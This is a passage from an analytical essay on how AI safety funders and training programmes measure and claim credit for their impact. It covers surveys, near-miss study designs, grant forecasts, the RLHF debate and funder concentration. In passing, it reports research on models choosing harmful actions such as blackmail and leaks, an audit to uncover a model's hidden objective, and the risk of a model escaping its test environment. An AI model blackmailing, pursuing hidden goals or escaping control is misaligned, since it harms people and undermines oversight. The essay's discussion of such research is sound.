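| Participants who first published on AI after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | $2,900–$14,000 |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | $7,600–$38,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | $3,600–$18,000 |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | $37,000–$187,000 |

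Arb Research considered the second row the most reliable and estimated a rate of 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. At that rate, a new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb put the middle of the range at $12,000 to $30,000, well below the roughly $80,000 it costs to fund an existing safety researcher for a year. Sam Holton, one of the two authors, expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had really changed, and was surprised by how many there seemed to be.

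Even the second row is a before-and-after comparison. Arb acknowledges that someone with no research experience who applies to an AI safety camp may already be planning a career in AI safety. Arb also points out that if the field is short of money and not of people, new researchers will not advance it, because they will compete for the same grants. The assessment was not fully independent, since the camp's organisers commissioned it and Holton and Yagudin disclose that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. The report presents one of those directors as a typical researcher whom the camp produced. But the method is open enough for a reader to choose a different row.

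BlueDot Impact followed 342 people who took its alignment course in 2022. It estimates that 18 of them were working on AI safety when they joined and that 123 were doing so by early 2024. But 85 of the additional 105 had already told BlueDot when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. Those 20 are about 6 percent of the class, which is within Arb's range for the camp.

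Some of the 20 might have changed their minds anyway, because ChatGPT came out and interest in AI surged in the two years after the course. But some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without the course. Rejected applicants in similar jobs would have been a useful comparison, because they lived through the same surge.

### One career, several claims

These programmes often train the same people. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and want to move on to a fellowship or a job. Someone who goes from BlueDot to ML4Good to MATS could appear as a success in three impact reports. CEEALAR, a residence for people working on projects like these, names ML4Good itself as the organisation it has plausibly had the most counterfactual impact on, because the organisers of ML4Good UK met there.

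Several programmes and funders could also claim credit for Apollo Research. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told MATS that it "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". He had begun safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Manifund's regrantors later supported Apollo. In Arb's survey, alumni of AI Safety Camp listed Apollo among the projects they had worked on with people they met at the camp. Each of these claims may be true, but giving every programme and funder full credit would count Apollo several times.

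Funders can limit this by asking people what influenced them instead of asking each programme whom it influenced. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed about 200 people it had chosen to invite, most of whom worked on or were interested in the long-term future. It guessed that the median respondent spent about three hours on the survey. Respondents listed anything that had increased the good they expected to do, including family, books and conversations, and then picked the four most important.

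Each item counted as one point, which the analysts split if the item named two influences. If someone listed a coaching session with 80,000 Hours, the organisation and the coach got half a point each. Each person had four points in total (a few early testers had five), so attending more programmes could not create extra credit. The method also counted influences other than programmes. Only about 45 to 50 percent of the 867 items clearly had to do with effective altruism or related communities, and the rest were things like an open-minded temperament or a supportive family.

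Open Philanthropy also showed respondents a list of 34 organisations, publications and meeting places and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the equivalent ratings for hindrance were worth the same numbers as negatives. An influence's credit was its share of all the points. These shares add up to 100% too, but people who rate everything generously affect the result more. The scale is also arbitrary, since another analyst could have made "helped a lot" worth 5 or 50.

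The results depended heavily on the wording. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of it unprompted. Local groups came fourth or seventh from the list, and first or joint first unprompted. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by leaving an organisation or publication out of their top four and later ranking it above one they had included. Respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names. Open Philanthropy recommended giving each measure about equal weight and disregarding its own ranking.

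Coefficient Giving repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60 percent of them included among their top four influences at least one programme or organisation funded by Coefficient Giving's team. University groups were the most common answer, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent. The 60 percent figure is a full count, like crediting a paper in full to every funder it acknowledges. Suppose 100 people each name four influences, and 60 of them include exactly one funded programme. A full count credits the programmes with 60 careers, while dividing each career equally among its four influences credits them with 15.

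The programmes' counterfactual impact depends on how many of the 60 would have stayed out of the field without them, which neither number measures. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the survey to support its view that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment. The survey is weak evidence for that because, like Project Hindsight, it started from the successes, covering people who were already in the field or likely to join. 80,000 Hours is also one of the programmes whose influence the figure measures.

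A stricter survey question can greatly reduce the number of people who credit an organisation. In a 2022 survey of its users, 80,000 Hours found that 59 percent said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum, had also influenced their career plans, but only 7 percent called it the most influential.

### Comparing fellows with those who just missed out

The auditor proposed a study like those of NIH applicants. A programme would take its old application scores, find the people just above and just below the admission cutoff, and check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most of the career information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so nobody would have to answer a survey. The programme would need either the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis for using their data. It could publicly register the plan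 in advance to prevent itself from shelving a disappointing result. Whoever classifies the careers should not know who was admitted.

The main practical difficulty is small samples. Suppose half of the applicants who narrowly miss a place end up in AI safety, and a fellowship raises this to 60 percent. A study would need about 390 people on each side of the admission cutoff for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 on each side per cohort, MATS would need about 20 cohorts, and its tenth ran in summer 2026. Smaller programmes admit only 12 to 30 people at a time. The auditor therefore suggested pooling data from many programmes, which would show whether they work on average but not which ones work.

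Selection at MATS also involves more than a single cutoff. About 2,200 people applied for the tenth cohort, roughly 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers. On the largest research track, a composite score determined who reached the final stage. That score provides a clear cutoff, but passing it does not guarantee a place. If applicants just above the cutoff had a 5 percent chance of an offer, the study would have to divide any difference in careers between them and those just below it by 0.05, which would magnify the random noise twentyfold. Comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first on that mentor's waiting list would avoid this problem, but it would produce many comparisons of only two people each.

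The NIH studies suggest two further weaknesses in this design. Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may join a different fellowship, just as rejected scientists found other grants, and the study would then compare MATS with the next-best programme rather than with no programme. The design also can't account for job replaceability. If ten fellows win jobs that would otherwise have gone to ten of the rejected applicants, the field gains nobody, but the fellows look better and the rejected applicants look worse.

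Someone who selects participants for ML4Good objected that the study would measure the wrong people. In their experience, the best three members of a class of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the programme exists mostly for those three. Comparing the 15th candidate with the 16th would not show how the programme affects the top three. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the cutoff.

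Both could be right. Suppose each of the top three will do 100 units of good and the programme adds 5 percent to that, while each of the other 12 will do 5 units and the programme accounts for 20 percent of it. The programme then adds 15 units through the top three and 12 through the other 12. A near-miss study would detect only the effect on the other 12, which is enough to decide whether to admit more people but not whether to run the programme at all.

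The objection also assumes that selectors can recognise the best people in advance. The ML4Good selector said that candidates from the bottom tenth of those admitted never turn out to be among the best. But a senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior safety researchers found that the two strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the best people are hard to recognise early, some of them will be among the near misses, and a large enough study would include them.

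### Why MATS has not done it

Kidd replied to the audit that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. It does not aim only at people who would otherwise never have been hired, though he said that many of its alumni fit that description. The value of a speed-up depends on how much time is left. Starting a year early adds about 3 percent to a thirty-year career, but it adds 20 percent or more if only the next five years matter because powerful AI will arrive by then, as Kidd fears. But a programme can also measure speed-up, by comparing how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place take to find their first job in the field.

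Another commenter had proposed choosing among the best applicants by lottery for one round, which would give much stronger evidence than a near-miss study. Kidd objected that mentors choose the fellows, work without pay and would not accept people they didn't want. He also thought that a weaker cohort could do lasting harm by wasting the best mentors' time, and that 6 to 18 months was too long to wait for results. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they mostly don't apply to a study of old applications, because it wouldn't affect whom mentors choose and, for earlier cohorts, the 18 months have already passed.

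Kidd also disputed that an outside evaluation would necessarily be better. Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed analyses of MATS but never shared them, and he believes that its staff understand the research better than most evaluators could. Near-term measures can mislead, because people in the field still disagree about whether some of its best-known work, such as training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, has made AI safer.

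This is a good reason to involve safety experts in judging the work, but a much weaker reason not to count who entered the field, since counting doesn't require judging whether the work is valuable. Critics added that comparing the grants on offer, as a funder does, differs from measuring what a programme caused, and that nobody can check an unpublished analysis. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. He would like to see an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety, and said he would fund one himself if it weren't an obvious conflict of interest.

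Coefficient Giving could ask for better evidence as a condition of its grants. In 2026 it held an open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers of all kinds, and received 474 applications. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and that the funder is considering a project to set clearer standards. Coefficient Giving still estimated that its grants would produce about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, a figure it calls early and uncertain. One of the 28 grants will pay to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries.

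## How do these ways of giving credit distort AI safety funding?

Economists and foundations developed most of these methods for results that people can eventually observe, such as a drug or a vaccinated child. Funders of AI safety research mainly hope to prevent disasters that may never come, and they must choose what to support years before anyone knows whether it helped. They therefore reward what they can see, which gives grantees a reason to produce it. Some of the resulting distortions are documented, while others are plausible but have not been measured.

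### Rewarding what outsiders can see

Citations, job placements, later fundraising and adoption by AI companies are common stand-ins for safety, but all of them can increase without AI becoming any safer.

The forecasting company FutureSearch tried a more demanding stand-in. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donations at the end of July 2026. The company's AI forecaster considered what would happen if donors gave each project none, part, or all of the money it still needed. For each case, it estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the project's new work. Passing citations did not count. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

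The forecast for a donation of nothing allows for what other funders would do instead. The gain from a full donation is therefore an estimate of counterfactual impact, which few funders attempt. The table gives half of the proposals, with a last column that divides the gain by the amount requested:

| Proposal | What outsiders would have to do | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
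|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Token taxes | An official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses or cites its methods for verifying AI training | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
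| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Two recognised safety groups adopt its output | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| Forethought | Two official documents act on its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| Timaeus | Two safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |
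| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite its journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

FutureSearch sorted its results by total gain and warned that the order did not measure merit. Dividing the gain by cost changes the order completely. AI Safety Camp gains as much as Transluce for about a fortieth of the money, and moves from the lower half of the list to first place.

Even the gain per dollar depends on the threshold FutureSearch chose. If a grant raises the expected number of official citations from four to eight, and citations arrive independently, the chance of getting at least two rises from 91 to nearly 100 percent, a gain of 9 points. A grant that raises the expected number from one to two increases that chance by 33 points, although it produces a quarter as many extra citations. The Tarbell Center's small gain may partly reflect the choice of threshold, because it was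 likely to pass without the money. Timaeus's small gain is better justified, because Timaeus had already merged into Resolution and FutureSearch therefore judged that a further donation would matter little.

Judging a project by public mentions can miss private use of its work. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Anthropic named one of them, Docent, in its report on Claude 4. No later report on a flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI has mentioned Transluce's tools, but FutureSearch's forecaster concluded that many laboratories and institutes already use them privately. It also concluded that companies name outside evaluators more readily than the makers of tools. It expected a donation to help mainly by paying for work on disclosure standards, which would make private use public. A donor who followed the forecast would therefore pay Transluce to get its existing users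 to name it, even if building a better tool would do more for safety.

The same reluctance to credit outsiders appears in the explanations for most of the 18 proposals. These explanations are not independent, because the forecaster drew on a shared set of related forecasts and lowered many of its estimates slightly for the same reason. But Transluce's absence from later reports is easy to check, and it means a count of public adoptions will miss some real ones.

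FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code. Claude put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55 percent, compared with FutureSearch's 39, because it accepted the group's own count of supporters. It put the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28 percent instead of 11, after finding favourable evidence that FutureSearch had missed. These disagreements are as large as most of the gains in the table. Seeing what happens in 2028 won't fully resolve them, because nobody will see how each project would have done with a different amount of money.

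Still, donors have to use some stand-in for impact, and a politician's signature or a company's published report is harder to obtain than a citation. FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake is not the same as impact. The danger is that funders may come to treat a high score as proof that a project made AI safer.

### When nobody agrees whether the work helped

People still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on human ratings of their answers, did more good than harm. Paul Christiano, who proposed impact certificates, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

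In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends RLHF work as safety research. He argues that researchers need to solve the simple problems of making AI do what people want before they can study the harder ones, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. His critics reply that a model that does what people want is easier to sell, so RLHF drew money into AI and left less time to make it safe.

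Christiano defends the early work on RLHF partly by arguing that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered commercially, so the work gave safety researchers a head start without bringing the products forward much. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they would not. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the commenter's two options leave out the possibility that the work made things happen sooner. But harm can come sooner too, so his defence works only if the early research advanced safety more than it advanced the industry.

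The two sides came closer when they used numbers. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase 2 to 5 percent. He then guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano thought his own work at OpenAI had saved the industry perhaps a few days.

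The closest thing to a test was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly after its release in early 2023. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF had made ChatGPT fit to sell. But this account of Bing's training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

When the total is this uncertain, we may not know whether a funder's share of it is positive or negative. Suppose RLHF brought 100 units of safety benefit and a funder deserves 20 percent of the credit for the total effect. If faster progress did 80 units of harm, the total is +20 and the funder's share is +4. If it did 120 units of harm, the total is −20 and the share is −4. Raising the estimate of harm by half therefore reverses the sign of the share, while doubling the funder's percentage would only double its size.

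A funder's share of the harm may also differ from its share of the benefit. We can use the Shapley value to calculate each separately, then subtract the harm from the benefit. If early work accounts for 20 percent of 100 units of benefit but only 5 percent of 120 units of harm, its net credit is 20 − 6 = 14 units, even though the method as a whole did more harm than good. Christiano's counterfactual amounts to a claim of this kind about his team.

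Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is harder to judge, because its purpose was influence. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

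Critics worry that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped it grow faster. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next funding round sooner or received more from its other early backers. If so, the grant replaced other money and hardly changed OpenAI's budget.

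A commenter replied that extra money buys more chances at a breakthrough, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of success, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. If the laboratory can already afford 300 draws, another 30 raise its chance only from 95.1 to 96.4 percent. Moskovitz disliked the analogy because, in his experience, investors will support a laboratory that shows progress short of a breakthrough. Either way, the effect of the money depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere.

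If OpenAI could have raised plenty of money without Open Philanthropy's grant, the grant can be credited only with the board seat and the endorsement. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's gain from the deal was the endorsement, since the grant was too small to matter to it. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement could attract safety-minded staff, who might make OpenAI more careful or make its models better.

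The value of the board seat is also unclear. Karnofsky later gave it up over a conflict of interest and supported Helen Toner as his successor. Toner was on the board when it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Someone reviewing the $30 million grant that October could have reached the opposite conclusion in December. Moskovitz noted that it is hard to show what difference any board member makes.

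Such disputes now affect grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside participants this year to review 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagree about the balance of good and harm. The panel can give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but it has no power to decide. This seems a better use of expertise than calculating more precise shares of credit for work that may have done more harm than good.

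### Credit for making AI more capable

Safety research that also makes a model more useful has a larger audience. Suppose two methods reduce risk equally and 20 safety researchers cite each, but one also improves products and gets another 80 citations from engineers. A funder who counts citations will give that method five times the credit. But companies had a commercial reason to develop it themselves, so its grant may have been less necessary than the other method's.

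Nobody seems to have measured whether safety papers with commercial uses earn more citations for the same safety benefit. The nearest evidence is about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (July 2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything more than general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, choosing the combination that best separated the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and their ranking by ability, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

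Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with general ability at 0.79 and 0.62. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these alignment tests were about as good at measuring ability as the ability tests. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with many other safety tests, and called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

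Later tests, which focus more on harmful behaviour, had different results. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found this largely unrelated to general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most prone to harmful choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most of the models more capable than it.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. The same scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when newer models brought the total to 40. The result is therefore weak evidence that ability makes models less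 safe, but better evidence that ability does not automatically make them safer.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-6.1-sol was by far the most capable model tested, but it scored barely higher on avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, a much less capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, adds that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict.

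The 2024 finding therefore does not apply to all safety tests, and a funder can now choose measures on which models don't score higher just because they are larger. But a test can be independent of ability and still be bad. Wang and colleagues found that a system that has learned nothing and labels every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise dangerous behaviour. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

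A safety method protects nobody until companies use it, and they are more likely to use one that improves their products. This is a good reason to fund safety work that also improves products when adoption is the obstacle, but not to assume that the most widely adopted method reduced risk the most.

### When later funding comes from one foundation

Organisations often cite the money their grantees later raised as evidence of success. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations in AI safety and related fields, reports $500 million in follow-on funding. BlueDot says participants in its week-long incubator have raised more than $10 million elsewhere. Like the share prices in Manifund's demonstration, these figures may largely reflect one foundation's opinion.

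AI safety has few large funders. Manifund gives these estimates, as of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
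| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the total | 72% | 54% |

The shares are rough because the $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI, some money appears in two rows, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Coefficient Giving's share is probably falling, but it could still be about as large as everyone else's combined.

*Announcing Trace* introduces a wider record, Manifund's database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003. It lists more than 700 funders, 4,500 grants and 1,800 recipients. The number of funders is a poor measure of the field's diversity, because a donor of $1,000 counts as much as Coefficient Giving. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals are guesses. The original records can also omit large grants. Coefficient Giving's public database, for example, leaves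 out its $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Separate funds may share a donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest. Moskovitz also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors make grants together. But both programmes use outside evaluators, so how his money is spent there may reflect other people's opinions. For anyone using later funding as evidence, who judged the project matters more than who provided the money.

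A large funder can also turn down work it considers valuable. Moskovitz has written that he generally believes certain areas are valuable in expectation, but that they burden the wider movement. His example is research on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences), which he fears makes people associate AI safety with "Terminator scenarios". A group in this area could fail to grow because of its effect on other people's reputations, and anyone who judged it by later fundraising would wrongly conclude that its research was poor. Moskovitz would like "a more diverse group of actors" to share this burden.

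Coefficient Giving has about 43 grantmaking staff on AI-focused teams and has information that outsiders don't. Its decision to renew a grant may well be better evidence than the opinions of ten small donors who each spend an hour on it. But ten organisations that all win its support have been judged by the same funder, and small funders who want to look successful have a reason to learn what Coefficient Giving likes.

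### Waiting for others, or claiming to be first

As in the vaccination example, a funder that gets credit for completing a project has a reason to let others pay first. Lightcone Commons shows how much the timing can matter. When it launched in July 2026, Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders gave $10 million. The others on the tentative list had offered at least $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without him, their total would have been about $9.3 million, and Tallinn could have withdrawn. On those figures, Moskovitz added about $15 million to the round, three times what he gave. An anonymous donor of $3 million added only that amount, because the others' total would still have been $11.3 million without it.

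By November the organisers expected to grant about $45 million. If Tallinn's share was still $10 million, the others were giving $35 million, and Moskovitz could have withdrawn without affecting Tallinn's pledge. Moskovitz's apparent leverage had disappeared because more people joined. A donor who wanted to maximise their apparent leverage would have waited to pledge until the total was just short of the target.

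There is no evidence that any of these donors did so, and funders have other reasons to wait for co-funders. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it often hesitated to supply too much of one organisation's budget, because the organisation might come to depend on it and be accountable to nobody else. A conditional pledge can also attract donors who would not otherwise have given, which is presumably why Tallinn made one.

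Some funders reduce the disadvantage of giving first. SFF gives about 40 people a combined budget of roughly $20 million for quick grants, outside the timetable of its main rounds. Lightcone Commons lets certain people make immediate grants and repays them from the first money its next round assigns to the same project. They are repaid only if the round supports the project, so they still have a reason to choose projects the evaluators will like. Someone who gives $50,000 to a project with a 40 percent chance of later support will get back $20,000 on average.

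Credit for being early causes the opposite problem. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* truthfully presents Manifund as the first funder of Timaeus, although Timaeus had already applied to two larger funders. If donors reward such claims, a funder could spend $1 million on $10,000 grants to 100 new groups. If one of them later raised $50 million, the funder could advertise a fifty-fold return on its whole budget, even if none of the groups had needed its money. This risk is plausible, but no one has shown that it is common, and some new groups can't begin without a small, quick grant.

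### Work that leaves few traces

Successful prevention looks like nothing happening. Suppose a safety programme cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a disaster then rises from 82 to 90 percent. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the programme works as if it does nothing, so they are almost no evidence that it works.

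Research that finds no problem, or shows that an approach does not work, can also save other people years of effort even if nobody adopts anything from it. Support work has a similar disadvantage. FutureSearch left out Mox, a community resource, and Doom Debates, a project to raise awareness of AI risk, because its question did not suit them. The choice was honest, but a donor who looked only at the 18 results would never consider either one.

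One remedy is to pay for the activity regardless of what it finds. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at risks such as a model escaping from its test environment before release. The prize rewards starting an inspection, so a company with good security can earn it without discovering a scandal. But somebody must judge whether the inspection was thorough, since a careless one will also find nothing.

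People may disagree about what safety funders changed even when the work is public. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026), who now works for Coefficient Giving, apologised for dismissing worries about AI in 2015. He praised several people who had taken them seriously, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. He credited Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. In the discussion that followed, a sceptic argued that companies would have done this research anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands.

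A defender of the safety movement responded with a quick count of citations to each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and the other companies were far behind. The defender compared this with an independent rating of the companies' safety practices. If customer demand were the main cause of interpretability research, companies with similar customers would probably do similar amounts of it, so the differences are some evidence for the movement's influence. But the count was rough and left out work that companies kept private. Researchers who wanted to study interpretability may also have chosen the companies best known for safety, and might have done the same work elsewhere.

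The two sides also discussed an experiment in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool and found the answer by searching the training data, so the tool was useful in this test but not necessary.

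None of this settles whether safety funders made interpretability research start earlier. A better test would compare when each company began such research and whether the people who started it had been through safety programmes or received safety grants. If the sceptic is right, companies with few such people would have begun at about the same time as the others, as their products became valuable enough for customers to ask how they worked.
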